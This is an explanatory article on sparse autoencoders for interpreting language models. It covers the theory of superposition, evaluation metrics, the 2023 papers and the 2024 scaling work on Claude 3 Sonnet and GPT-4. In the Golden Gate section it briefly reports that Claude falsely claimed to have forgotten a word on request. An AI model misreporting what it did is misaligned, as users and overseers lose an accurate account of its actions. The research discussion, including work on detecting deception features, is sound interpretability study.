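# Sparse autoencoder features: from the optimism of 2023 to the negative downstream results of 2025

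## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the numbers that a larger one, usually a language model, computes at some point in its processing. It rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary of many thousands. If each pattern stands for one recognisable concept, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences, the list of active patterns shows in readable terms what the model represents at that moment. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it.

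Papers published in 2023 reported that these patterns largely represented single concepts, and laboratories soon applied the method to much larger models. Between October 2024 and March 2025, several groups tested SAEs on practical tasks and found that simpler methods worked better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then made SAE research a lower priority.

### Neurons, the residual stream and superposition

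Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers these layers compute are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream, which at each token position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but many more neurons write to it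 than it has dimensions. A single block of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there have been about 100 neurons for each dimension.

The direct way to read such a network would be to take one neuron at a time, collect the texts on which it fires strongly, and look for what they share. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) links early attempts to do this to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which takes the single neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one neuron may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one concept.

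*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper by a group mostly at the AI company Anthropic, proposed the superposition hypothesis as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. When several concepts are present, the activation is the weighted sum of their directions. Only as many vectors as there are dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be *nearly* perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because the directions overlap, a detector for one concept picks up a faint false signal, called interference, whenever another concept is active. If each concept is rare, few are active at once and the false signals stay small.

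The toy models were tiny networks trained to compress a list of feature values into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The output passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Given five features that were nearly always active, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it could store more than two. It represented five equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, as the corners of a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions. These experiments showed that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

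Superposition is also distinct from polysemanticity, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out. A network with no more concepts than dimensions could still have polysemantic neurons if its concept directions don't line up with the neurons. Rotating the axes would then be enough to separate the concepts. Under superposition, there are more concepts than axes, so no rotation can separate them all, and a researcher needs a dictionary with more entries than dimensions.

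Anthropic was interested in the problem for safety reasons. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could try to support claims such as "no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in this computation". Elhage and colleagues considered training models without superposition, which they expected to reduce performance, and finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training. SAEs are an attempt at the latter.

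### The equations

Let x be an activation vector. An SAE has an encoder, which computes a list f of latent activations, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE. The latent's row of E determines when it fires, and its column of D, called the decoder direction, is what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent's feature is the concept or direction it is supposed to stand for, though many papers call the latent itself a feature. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. A typical SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions.

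Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts relative to the error. Reducing one term usually increases the other, since for a given method and dictionary size a sparser description is normally less faithful. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts or to human readers, so researchers can only hope that sparse reconstruction tends to produce interpretable latents.

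The main versions differ in how they enforce sparsity, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, compare them:

- A ReLU SAE zeroes negative values and penalises the sum of the latent activations (the L1 penalty), which also shrinks the activations that ought to be large.
- A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values for each input and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty.
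- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it, leaves the rest unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

The thresholds address a weakness of the plain ReLU. Interference often leaves a small positive signal for a concept that is absent. A ReLU SAE can suppress this signal by lowering the constant b, but that also lowers the signals for concepts that are present. A separate threshold can set the small signals to zero without changing the larger ones.

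### A worked example with three features

Three features can be represented in a plane by directions 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours as the features, with red at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2). An encoder can take the dot product of the activation with each direction and apply a ReLU. A decoder can then add up the directions, each scaled by its encoder output.

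| Active features | Activation | Dot products (red, green, blue) | After ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Red at 1, green at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| Red at 1, green at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reconstruction is exact. When red and green are equally active, their overlap halves both signals, so the right latents fire but the SAE recovers only half of the vector. If green is less than half as strong as red, it disappears from the reconstruction. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the second row, but red would then come out at 2 in the first.

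The last row shows a different kind of failure. Three equal features cancel to zero, so the activation is the same as if none were active, and no method could tell the two cases apart. Similarly, a dark red, with red at ⅓ and nothing else, gives the same vector as a salmon with red at 1 and the other two at ⅔. Sparsity makes recovery possible, because the vector determines the features uniquely as long as no more than two are active.

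So in the second and third rows, the information is still in the activation, but the encoder fails to extract it. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas an SAE uses one pass through a fixed encoder. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinearity can return the right code for every sparse combination, even where that code is unique. The resulting shortfall relative to sparse coding is called the "amortisation gap", which *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats as a trade-off for speed.

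Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider an easier task, in which features are only on or off and the goal is to identify which are on. A single step of the same kind as in the table then succeeds with high probability for randomly chosen features, provided that the typical number active is at most of the order of d/log n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of features. To guarantee success for every possible combination, the limit falls to the order of √d. Both results assume that the feature directions are known, but an SAE also has to learn them. In experiments with synthetic data, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes most of the shortfall to the learned directions, because replacing the encoder with a proper search on the same dictionary did not close the gap.

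### Why nobody can check the features against a list

In the colour example, the directions were given. Engineers write the procedure that trains a language model, but that procedure sets the weights without recording which concepts the model comes to represent or in which directions. Human labels don't solve this, because people can only label concepts they have thought of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

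There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and wrote with one of them in mind, roughly a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They advised against settling on this definition too early. It is also hard to use as a test because it refers to a network that nobody has built.

Researchers therefore judged SAEs mostly by proxy metrics, scores of the SAE itself and not of any job done with it.

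**L0** is the average number of latents active on a token. A low L0 means a short description, which is easier to read, but L0 doesn't measure whether the description is right.

**Explained variance** measures how close the reconstruction comes to the activation. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's mean squared error to the error from always predicting the average activation, so 0 is no better than predicting the average and 1 is perfect. It weights each part of the activation by its size, but a small part may still strongly affect what the model does next.

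**Loss recovered** addresses that weakness. Researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They score the result on a scale from 0, the loss with the activation deleted, to 1, the model's normal loss. If the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE is 3.2 and the loss with the activation deleted is 10, then loss recovered is 6.8/7, or 97 percent. The percentage is high largely because deleting the activation hurts prediction so much, which is one reason to report the plain increase in loss, here 0.2, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do. Both numbers measure only how well the model predicts ordinary text, and a reconstruction could score well with latents that no one can interpret.

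The **automated interpretability score** measures how well a written explanation of a latent predicts its activations. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' version, the language model Gemini Flash wrote the explanation after reading texts on which the latent fired to different degrees. It then used the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would fire on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. A high score is evidence that someone can describe when the latent fires, though the evidence is weaker here because the predictions were for the same texts used to write the explanation. The score doesn't show whether the model being studied uses the concept, or whether the latent fires on every instance of it. A randomly initialised SAE scored much worse than trained ones but clearly above zero.

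*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested how reliably good proxy scores indicate that an SAE has found the right features. They built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. Four kinds of SAE all reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK found 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent and the others almost none. An SAE can therefore have high explained variance even if most of its dictionary is wrong, although real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than ones built from random directions.

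Korznikov and colleagues could not count true features in real models, so they compared trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed random or close to it. The restricted versions scored nearly as well as the trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and explained variance (0.79 against 0.85). I don't think this shows that trained SAEs learn nothing, because one of the three restrictions is mild. It keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, which still leaves a lot of room for training in a space of 2,304 dimensions. But the usual scores distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones much less sharply than their users had assumed.

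### The jobs on which SAEs met simpler methods

In July 2024, *Jumping Ahead* warned that nobody knew how well such measures track what makes an SAE useful. The alternative is to test SAEs on a downstream task, which can be defined without mentioning interpretability and on which another method might do better. Three such tasks became the main tests, each with an established baseline method for comparison.

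One task is detecting a concept, such as whether a request is harmful. The baseline is a linear probe. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, record the model's activations, and fit a direction w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The SAE alternative is a classifier restricted to a few latents, sometimes just one. The two methods are similar, since each latent also takes a dot product with the activation and applies a cutoff. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. The probe's advantage is that its direction is fitted to exactly that concept.

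Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. To steer with an SAE, researchers set one latent's activation to a chosen value α, decode, and add back the part of the original activation x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, this only moves x along the latent's decoder direction d. If the latent's activation was f, the edited activation is x + (α − f)d. The baseline is prompting, such as instructing the model to bring baseball into every answer, which requires no access to the activations.

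The remaining task is unlearning, making a model lose specified knowledge, such as how to build weapons, while keeping the rest. Jørgensen and Hansen describe SAE-based unlearning as steering used to remove knowledge, in which researchers find the latents that fire on the unwanted subject and hold them at zero or a negative value. The competing method is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training so that it does badly on the unwanted subject but as well as before on everything else. An unlearning method fails if it erases the knowledge by damaging the model in general.

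## What did the 2023 papers show, and what did they leave untested?

SAEs belong to a family of methods called dictionary learning, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to model the visual cortex. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) traces its use on neural networks back to word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words. Arora et al. (2018), among others, used sparse coding to find linear structure in these vectors, and Yun et al. (2021) later fit a dictionary to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a new reason to try the method.

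### Recovering known features from toy data

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tested a plain SAE on artificial activations built from known directions. *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes data with twice as many directions as dimensions, in which some directions were more common than others and some tended to occur together. After training, the researchers matched each true direction to the most similar decoder direction and averaged the similarities.

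The SAE recovered nearly all the true directions, to the authors' "slight surprise". They had thought it might reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions, and it did so when the sparsity penalty was too weak. But the method still worked across an almost tenfold range of penalties, and with dictionaries up to eight times too large.

Results on a small six-layer language model were much less clear. The model's true features were unknown, so the researchers looked for patterns that had accompanied success on the toy data. One was agreement between SAEs of different sizes, which should learn similar features if they have both found the true ones. On the language model, SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different features. Conjecture suggested several possible reasons, including too little training, noise, and too little superposition in the toy data. The last looks plausible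 in hindsight, because most SAEs found few of the true directions in Korznikov and colleagues' more crowded synthetic data.

In June 2023, other researchers repeated the toy experiment in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* and described the original method as working on simulated data but struggling on real models. Two papers that autumn supplied the missing evidence from language models.

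### Interpretability scores and a causal test

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, published the earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, on 15 September 2023. They mainly studied the 512- and 1,024-dimensional residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Training one SAE took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

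For the automated interpretability score, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each latent from five passages that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on ten other passages, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues scored directions from four other sources: the model's coordinate axes, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions.

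With 150 directions from each source, the SAE latents had the highest average score in the early layers. Their lead shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE offered hardly any improvement. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, in arbitrary order, scored as follows:

| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
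|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average is about 0.31, so "highly interpretable" is best read as "more interpretable than the alternatives". When Cunningham and colleagues used only random passages, all the scores fell considerably, though the SAE still scored highest. They expected the random-only scores to underestimate the true correlation, because a small random sample seldom includes a passage on which a rare latent fires strongly.

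To test whether the latents affected the model's output, Cunningham and colleagues used indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They ran the model on this base sentence and on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then tried to make the model treat the base sentence like the altered one by changing only a few latents:

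x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

Here x is the base sentence's activation at one token, cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are latent j's activations on the base and altered sentences, and fⱼ is its decoder direction. The sum is over the chosen latents. A search procedure ranked the latents by how much each edit helped, and the researchers measured how much the model's predictions still differed from those for the altered sentence.

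In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing SAE latents reduced this difference by a given amount with fewer and smaller changes than editing along PCA directions. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, which is good evidence that sparsity mattered. However, the sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target, no matter how many latents the researchers edited, because the edits don't change the part of the base sentence's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

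An SAE could leave out a substantial amount of information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which corresponds to an increase of 0.47 nats in cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

Another limitation is that a monosemantic latent can miss many instances of its concept. Cunningham and colleagues presented as a success a latent that fired almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s", as in "let's". But the latent missed some apostrophes, such as those in "I'll" and "don't", which other latents covered.

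### A one-layer transformer in detail

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. Its researchers had first tried to train models without superposition. In the resulting networks, neurons usually fired one at a time, but many were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each predicting a different next token.

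If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both. This result persuaded the group to look for features in ordinary models after training.

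"Towards Monosemanticity" used SAEs instead of stronger dictionary-learning methods partly because SAEs could handle billions of examples. Another reason was that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations. An SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the model, so the two should be able to read similar features.

"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a one-layer model with a 128-dimensional residual stream and a block of 512 neurons. The researchers trained the model on 100 billion tokens, then trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the neurons, not the residual stream. Dictionary sizes ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerned one with 4,096. Because the model had no later layers, a latent's effect on the output was nearly linear, and the researchers could read off which tokens it made more likely.

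Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid judging them only by their strongest examples, he rated separate ranges of activation strength, 412 ranges from 162 latents and neurons. Scores went up to 14 and reflected his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and whether the activations and output effects fitted it. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

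Anthropic's language model Claude also wrote explanations of latents and neurons, then used them to predict activations. Its predictions were much more accurate for latents. It then used the same explanations to predict which tokens each latent or neuron would make more likely, and was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries in each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. On the activation-prediction test, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the real model's. Many of them fired on a single token, such as "span", which made their activations easy to explain and predict. The real model's latents did better in the human ratings and on the test of output effects, where the shuffled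 model scored close to chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar SAE quality metrics for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers. A good automated score for activations is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the model learned.

### Arabic script, DNA and base64

The detailed case studies are stronger evidence because Bricken and colleagues checked both when a latent fired and what it did. They studied latents for four kinds of text that a simple rule can recognise, including base64, which writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They acknowledged picking these latents because they were easy to analyse. For each one, they also looked for a matching latent in a second transformer trained from a different random start.

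| Latent | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with its match in the second model | Likely source of disagreement with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other latents cover some tokens, such as the prefix "al-" |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 | The rule misses sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | The rule also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent |
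| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another latent fires on the first part of characters split into two tokens |

Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fired. That share rose from 25 percent for the weakest activations to 98 percent for the strongest. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and the researchers found that when they held a latent at a high value, the model generated text that matched the latent's interpretation. No single neuron was equivalent to the Arabic latent, and the one that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

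The number of base64 latents grew with the dictionary, from one among 512 latents to three among 4,096 and many more among 16,384. Bricken and colleagues call this "feature splitting". Of the three in the 4,096-latent dictionary, one activated more on letters and another more on digits. The distinction is useful to the model because its tokeniser merges neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit.

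The third feature puzzled the researchers until they decoded its examples and found that it fired on base64 strings that encoded ordinary text. They probably wouldn't have thought to collect labelled examples of such strings, so this feature is the best illustration in either paper of what an unsupervised method can add.

Splitting can also produce distinctions with no obvious use. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of fine-grained features exists and that smaller dictionaries summarise it, in which case the exact size matters less. They also allowed that the "correct number of features" might not be well defined. Cunningham and colleagues found a hint of the same problem when they varied the sparsity penalty and saw a smooth trade-off between sparsity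 and accuracy, with no bend to mark a natural stopping point.

### The limits that Anthropic reported

The main dictionary recovered 79 percent of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5 percent. Bricken and colleagues thought these percentages made the method look better than it was, since a transformer trained from scratch with only a small block of neurons could score about as high. They did not consider their latents completely monosemantic, because weak activations often did not fit the interpretation. More fundamentally, they had no systematic way to tell a good feature from a bad one, and described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent.

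Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the core results on another one-layer model and contributed a summary to the paper. A significant fraction of his latents were interpretable. But more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

### What the researchers expected next

Bricken and colleagues listed what a good decomposition would make possible, including monitoring a network for a particular feature and changing its behaviour in predictable ways. Cunningham and colleagues mentioned "targeted model editing" and hoped their work was a step towards the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had wanted for safety reasons. Both groups presented these as uses that the right features could make possible, and neither had yet tried them on a practical problem.

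In its October announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic wrote that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". In the accompanying paper, it similarly anticipated "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", of a kind that large AI companies have experience with. For a block of 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would need about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the original model.

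The claim about engineering fits poorly with the paper's own account of its limits. Without a reliable test for good features, a laboratory could build a larger dictionary and still not know whether it was better. This was a scientific problem that more computing power would not have solved. The expense of training was also a real obstacle, and laboratories did go on to train SAEs on much larger models in 2024.

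When Sharkey later reviewed Conjecture's report, he expected SAEs to be "a pretty central method" in the field for the foreseeable future, though he cautioned that the future was hard to predict. He also thought SAEs probably didn't learn the features that matter most to how a network functions, and that the features they did learn were probably too granular.

### The comparisons that were missing

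By the end of 2023, there was good evidence that SAE latents were easier to interpret than neurons, at least in small models, and that some of them affected outputs in the way their interpretations implied. Papers had also measured how much worse a model's predictions became when SAE reconstructions replaced its real activations. But nearly all the comparisons were with other ways of describing a whole layer (neurons, random directions, PCA, ICA or other SAEs). The papers rarely compared SAEs with the methods someone would otherwise use for a particular task.

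Bricken and colleagues measured how well one latent tracked a rule for detecting Arabic script. The rule could also have supplied labels for a linear probe on the same 512 neurons, but nobody trained one. The correlation of 0.74 therefore shows that the latent is related to Arabic, but not whether it is a good detector. The base64 figure is even harder to interpret, because a low correlation could result from a poor latent or a poor rule.

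The sentences about Alice and Bob came closest to a downstream task, because they involved a specific change in behaviour and a measure of success. But when pairs of sentences differ only in a name, a researcher could instead compute the average difference between their activations and add it to the residual stream. Cunningham and colleagues did not compare SAE latents with this method. They set out to compare them with PCA components, and showed that the latents isolate the behaviour better.

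Anthropic's one-layer model could continue text but was far too weak to follow instructions, so steering could not be fairly compared with prompting. Neither group tried to remove a body of knowledge from a model and check what else it lost. Small models were sensible for testing whether the method worked at all, but they had few abilities worth detecting, steering or erasing.

At least two of the Cunningham paper's authors, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart, had already thought of the missing comparison with baselines. On 21 September 2023, they published a list of research ideas, *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work*. They proposed looking for features related to truth, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and asked, "Do they generalize better than baselines?"

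## How did the method spread in 2024, and how was progress measured?

Riggs and Ewart's question about baselines went largely unanswered for about a year. In early 2024, researchers were more concerned with whether SAEs would work on large models at all. In a progress update that April, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them.

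The update already contained mixed results on one practical use. The team took steering vectors (directions other researchers had found for changing a model's output) and used SAEs to break them down into latents. The vectors were highly interpretable. Building new vectors from latents improved steering in some cases, but in others the team struggled to improve it. The team also found automated interpretability scores useful, but warned that they could introduce systematic biases.

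### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic published the best-known scaling result on 21 May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Anthropic withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, so the cost of the work is hard to judge.

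| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Latents still in use | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

A dead latent is one that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance.

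Many latents responded to abstract concepts. One fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When the researchers clamped this latent, holding it at a high value while the model ran, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model responded to buggy code with the output that the corrected code would have produced. Some latents also fired on images of their concept, although the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text.

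To check what the latents responded to, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating texts for each of four chosen latents. The strongest activations all fitted the interpretation well, while weaker ones fitted less reliably. This measures *specificity*, or whether the concept is present when the latent fires. *Sensitivity*, or whether the latent fires when the concept is present, was harder to measure. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active one on each. That is encouraging, but it covers only one famous landmark. A detector for harmful requests would need good sensitivity across many kinds of request, and the researchers had no general way to measure it.

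The largest dictionary was also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. The chance of having one passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens has about an even chance of getting its own latent when the dictionary has about a billion latents in use.

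An SAE may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to specify New York City. But someone who wants to monitor a rare concept would have to find the right combination. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model did, unless researchers found more efficient methods.

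### Golden Gate Claude

The most famous latent in the dictionary of 34 million latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers clamped it to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic then ran a 24-hour online research demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, using a version of the model with this latent amplified. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported in *Golden Gate Claude* that the model's first suggestion for naming a pet pelican was "Golden Gate", and he called the model "absurdly fun and weird".

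The demonstration made SAEs easy to understand. It also provided causal evidence, because the researchers had chosen the latent from the texts on which it fired, and turning it up in unrelated conversations produced behaviour that matched those texts. It could not show that SAEs were a good way to control a model, since an instruction to keep mentioning the bridge might have worked as well. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they were testing whether latents had the expected effects, not trying to improve steering, and that they had not rigorously compared their latents with other steering methods.

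They did make a small comparison in a few case studies, using the same positive and negative examples they had used to find a latent. They subtracted the average activation on the negative examples from that on the positive ones, which gives a simple probe direction. None of these directions was interpretable from the texts that activated it most strongly. In most cases, adding the direction to the activations also failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where clamping the latent had worked.

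This result favours SAEs, but only when examples are very scarce. With hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, a probe would have a much better chance. The latent drew on everything the SAE had learned from its training data, while the probe direction came from a handful of prompts. Templeton and colleagues made this point themselves, describing dictionary learning as a large one-time effort that makes each later search for a concept easy. They left open whether the advantage mattered in practice.

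Another part of the argument applied however many examples were available. The researchers had asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it falsely replied that it had. Among the latents active just before the answer, they found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Clamping this latent to twice its maximum produced an answer that included the word and stated that Claude could not forget it. The researchers doubted they would have thought to build a probe for internal conflict in advance.

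### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The team trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. They took the activations from five-sixths of the way through the model and gave it only 64 tokens of text at a time, which they acknowledged might be too few to bring out its most interesting behaviour.

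Their main contributions were practical. They used the TopK design and found two ways to keep latents alive. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE missed. Only 7 percent of the latents in their largest SAE were dead, compared with 65 percent in Anthropic's largest.

Gao and colleagues also found scaling laws. The lowest reconstruction error achievable with a given amount of computing power followed a power law, so researchers could predict roughly how much a larger training run would reduce it. But larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly for these models.

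"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" assessed reconstruction quality with unusual care. Its 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2 percent on the loss-recovered measure, but the paper argued that this figure was inflated because the measure's baseline, deleting the residual stream, damages the model so much. It instead estimated how much training compute a language model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 did with the SAE in place. The estimate was about 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute, which reveals a large loss that isn't obvious from the 98.2 percent score.

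A large fraction of the latents' randomly sampled activations were also "not yet adequately monosemantic", especially in GPT-4. Gao and colleagues believed that better techniques and greater scale might solve this. They suggested that others study applications to steering, anomaly detection and circuit-finding, and which metrics best predict success in those applications.

OpenAI released its code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an older open model. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) later tested Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents. Releases like Gemma Scope let outside researchers test SAEs on models capable enough for practical tasks without first paying to train the SAEs.

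### Ranking designs by reconstruction error

Interest in better sparse autoencoder designs grew quickly. Karvonen and colleagues list ten new variants from 2024, without claiming to be complete. They found that most such work mainly measured whether reconstruction improved at a given level of sparsity.

Researchers compare designs by training each one several times with different sparsity settings and plotting reconstruction error against L0, which gives one curve per design. A design whose curve lies entirely below another's reconstructs activations more accurately for any number of active latents. Researchers call this a Pareto improvement, because neither accuracy nor sparsity has become worse. In its April update, DeepMind announced a forthcoming design that it called a "moderate Pareto-improvement".

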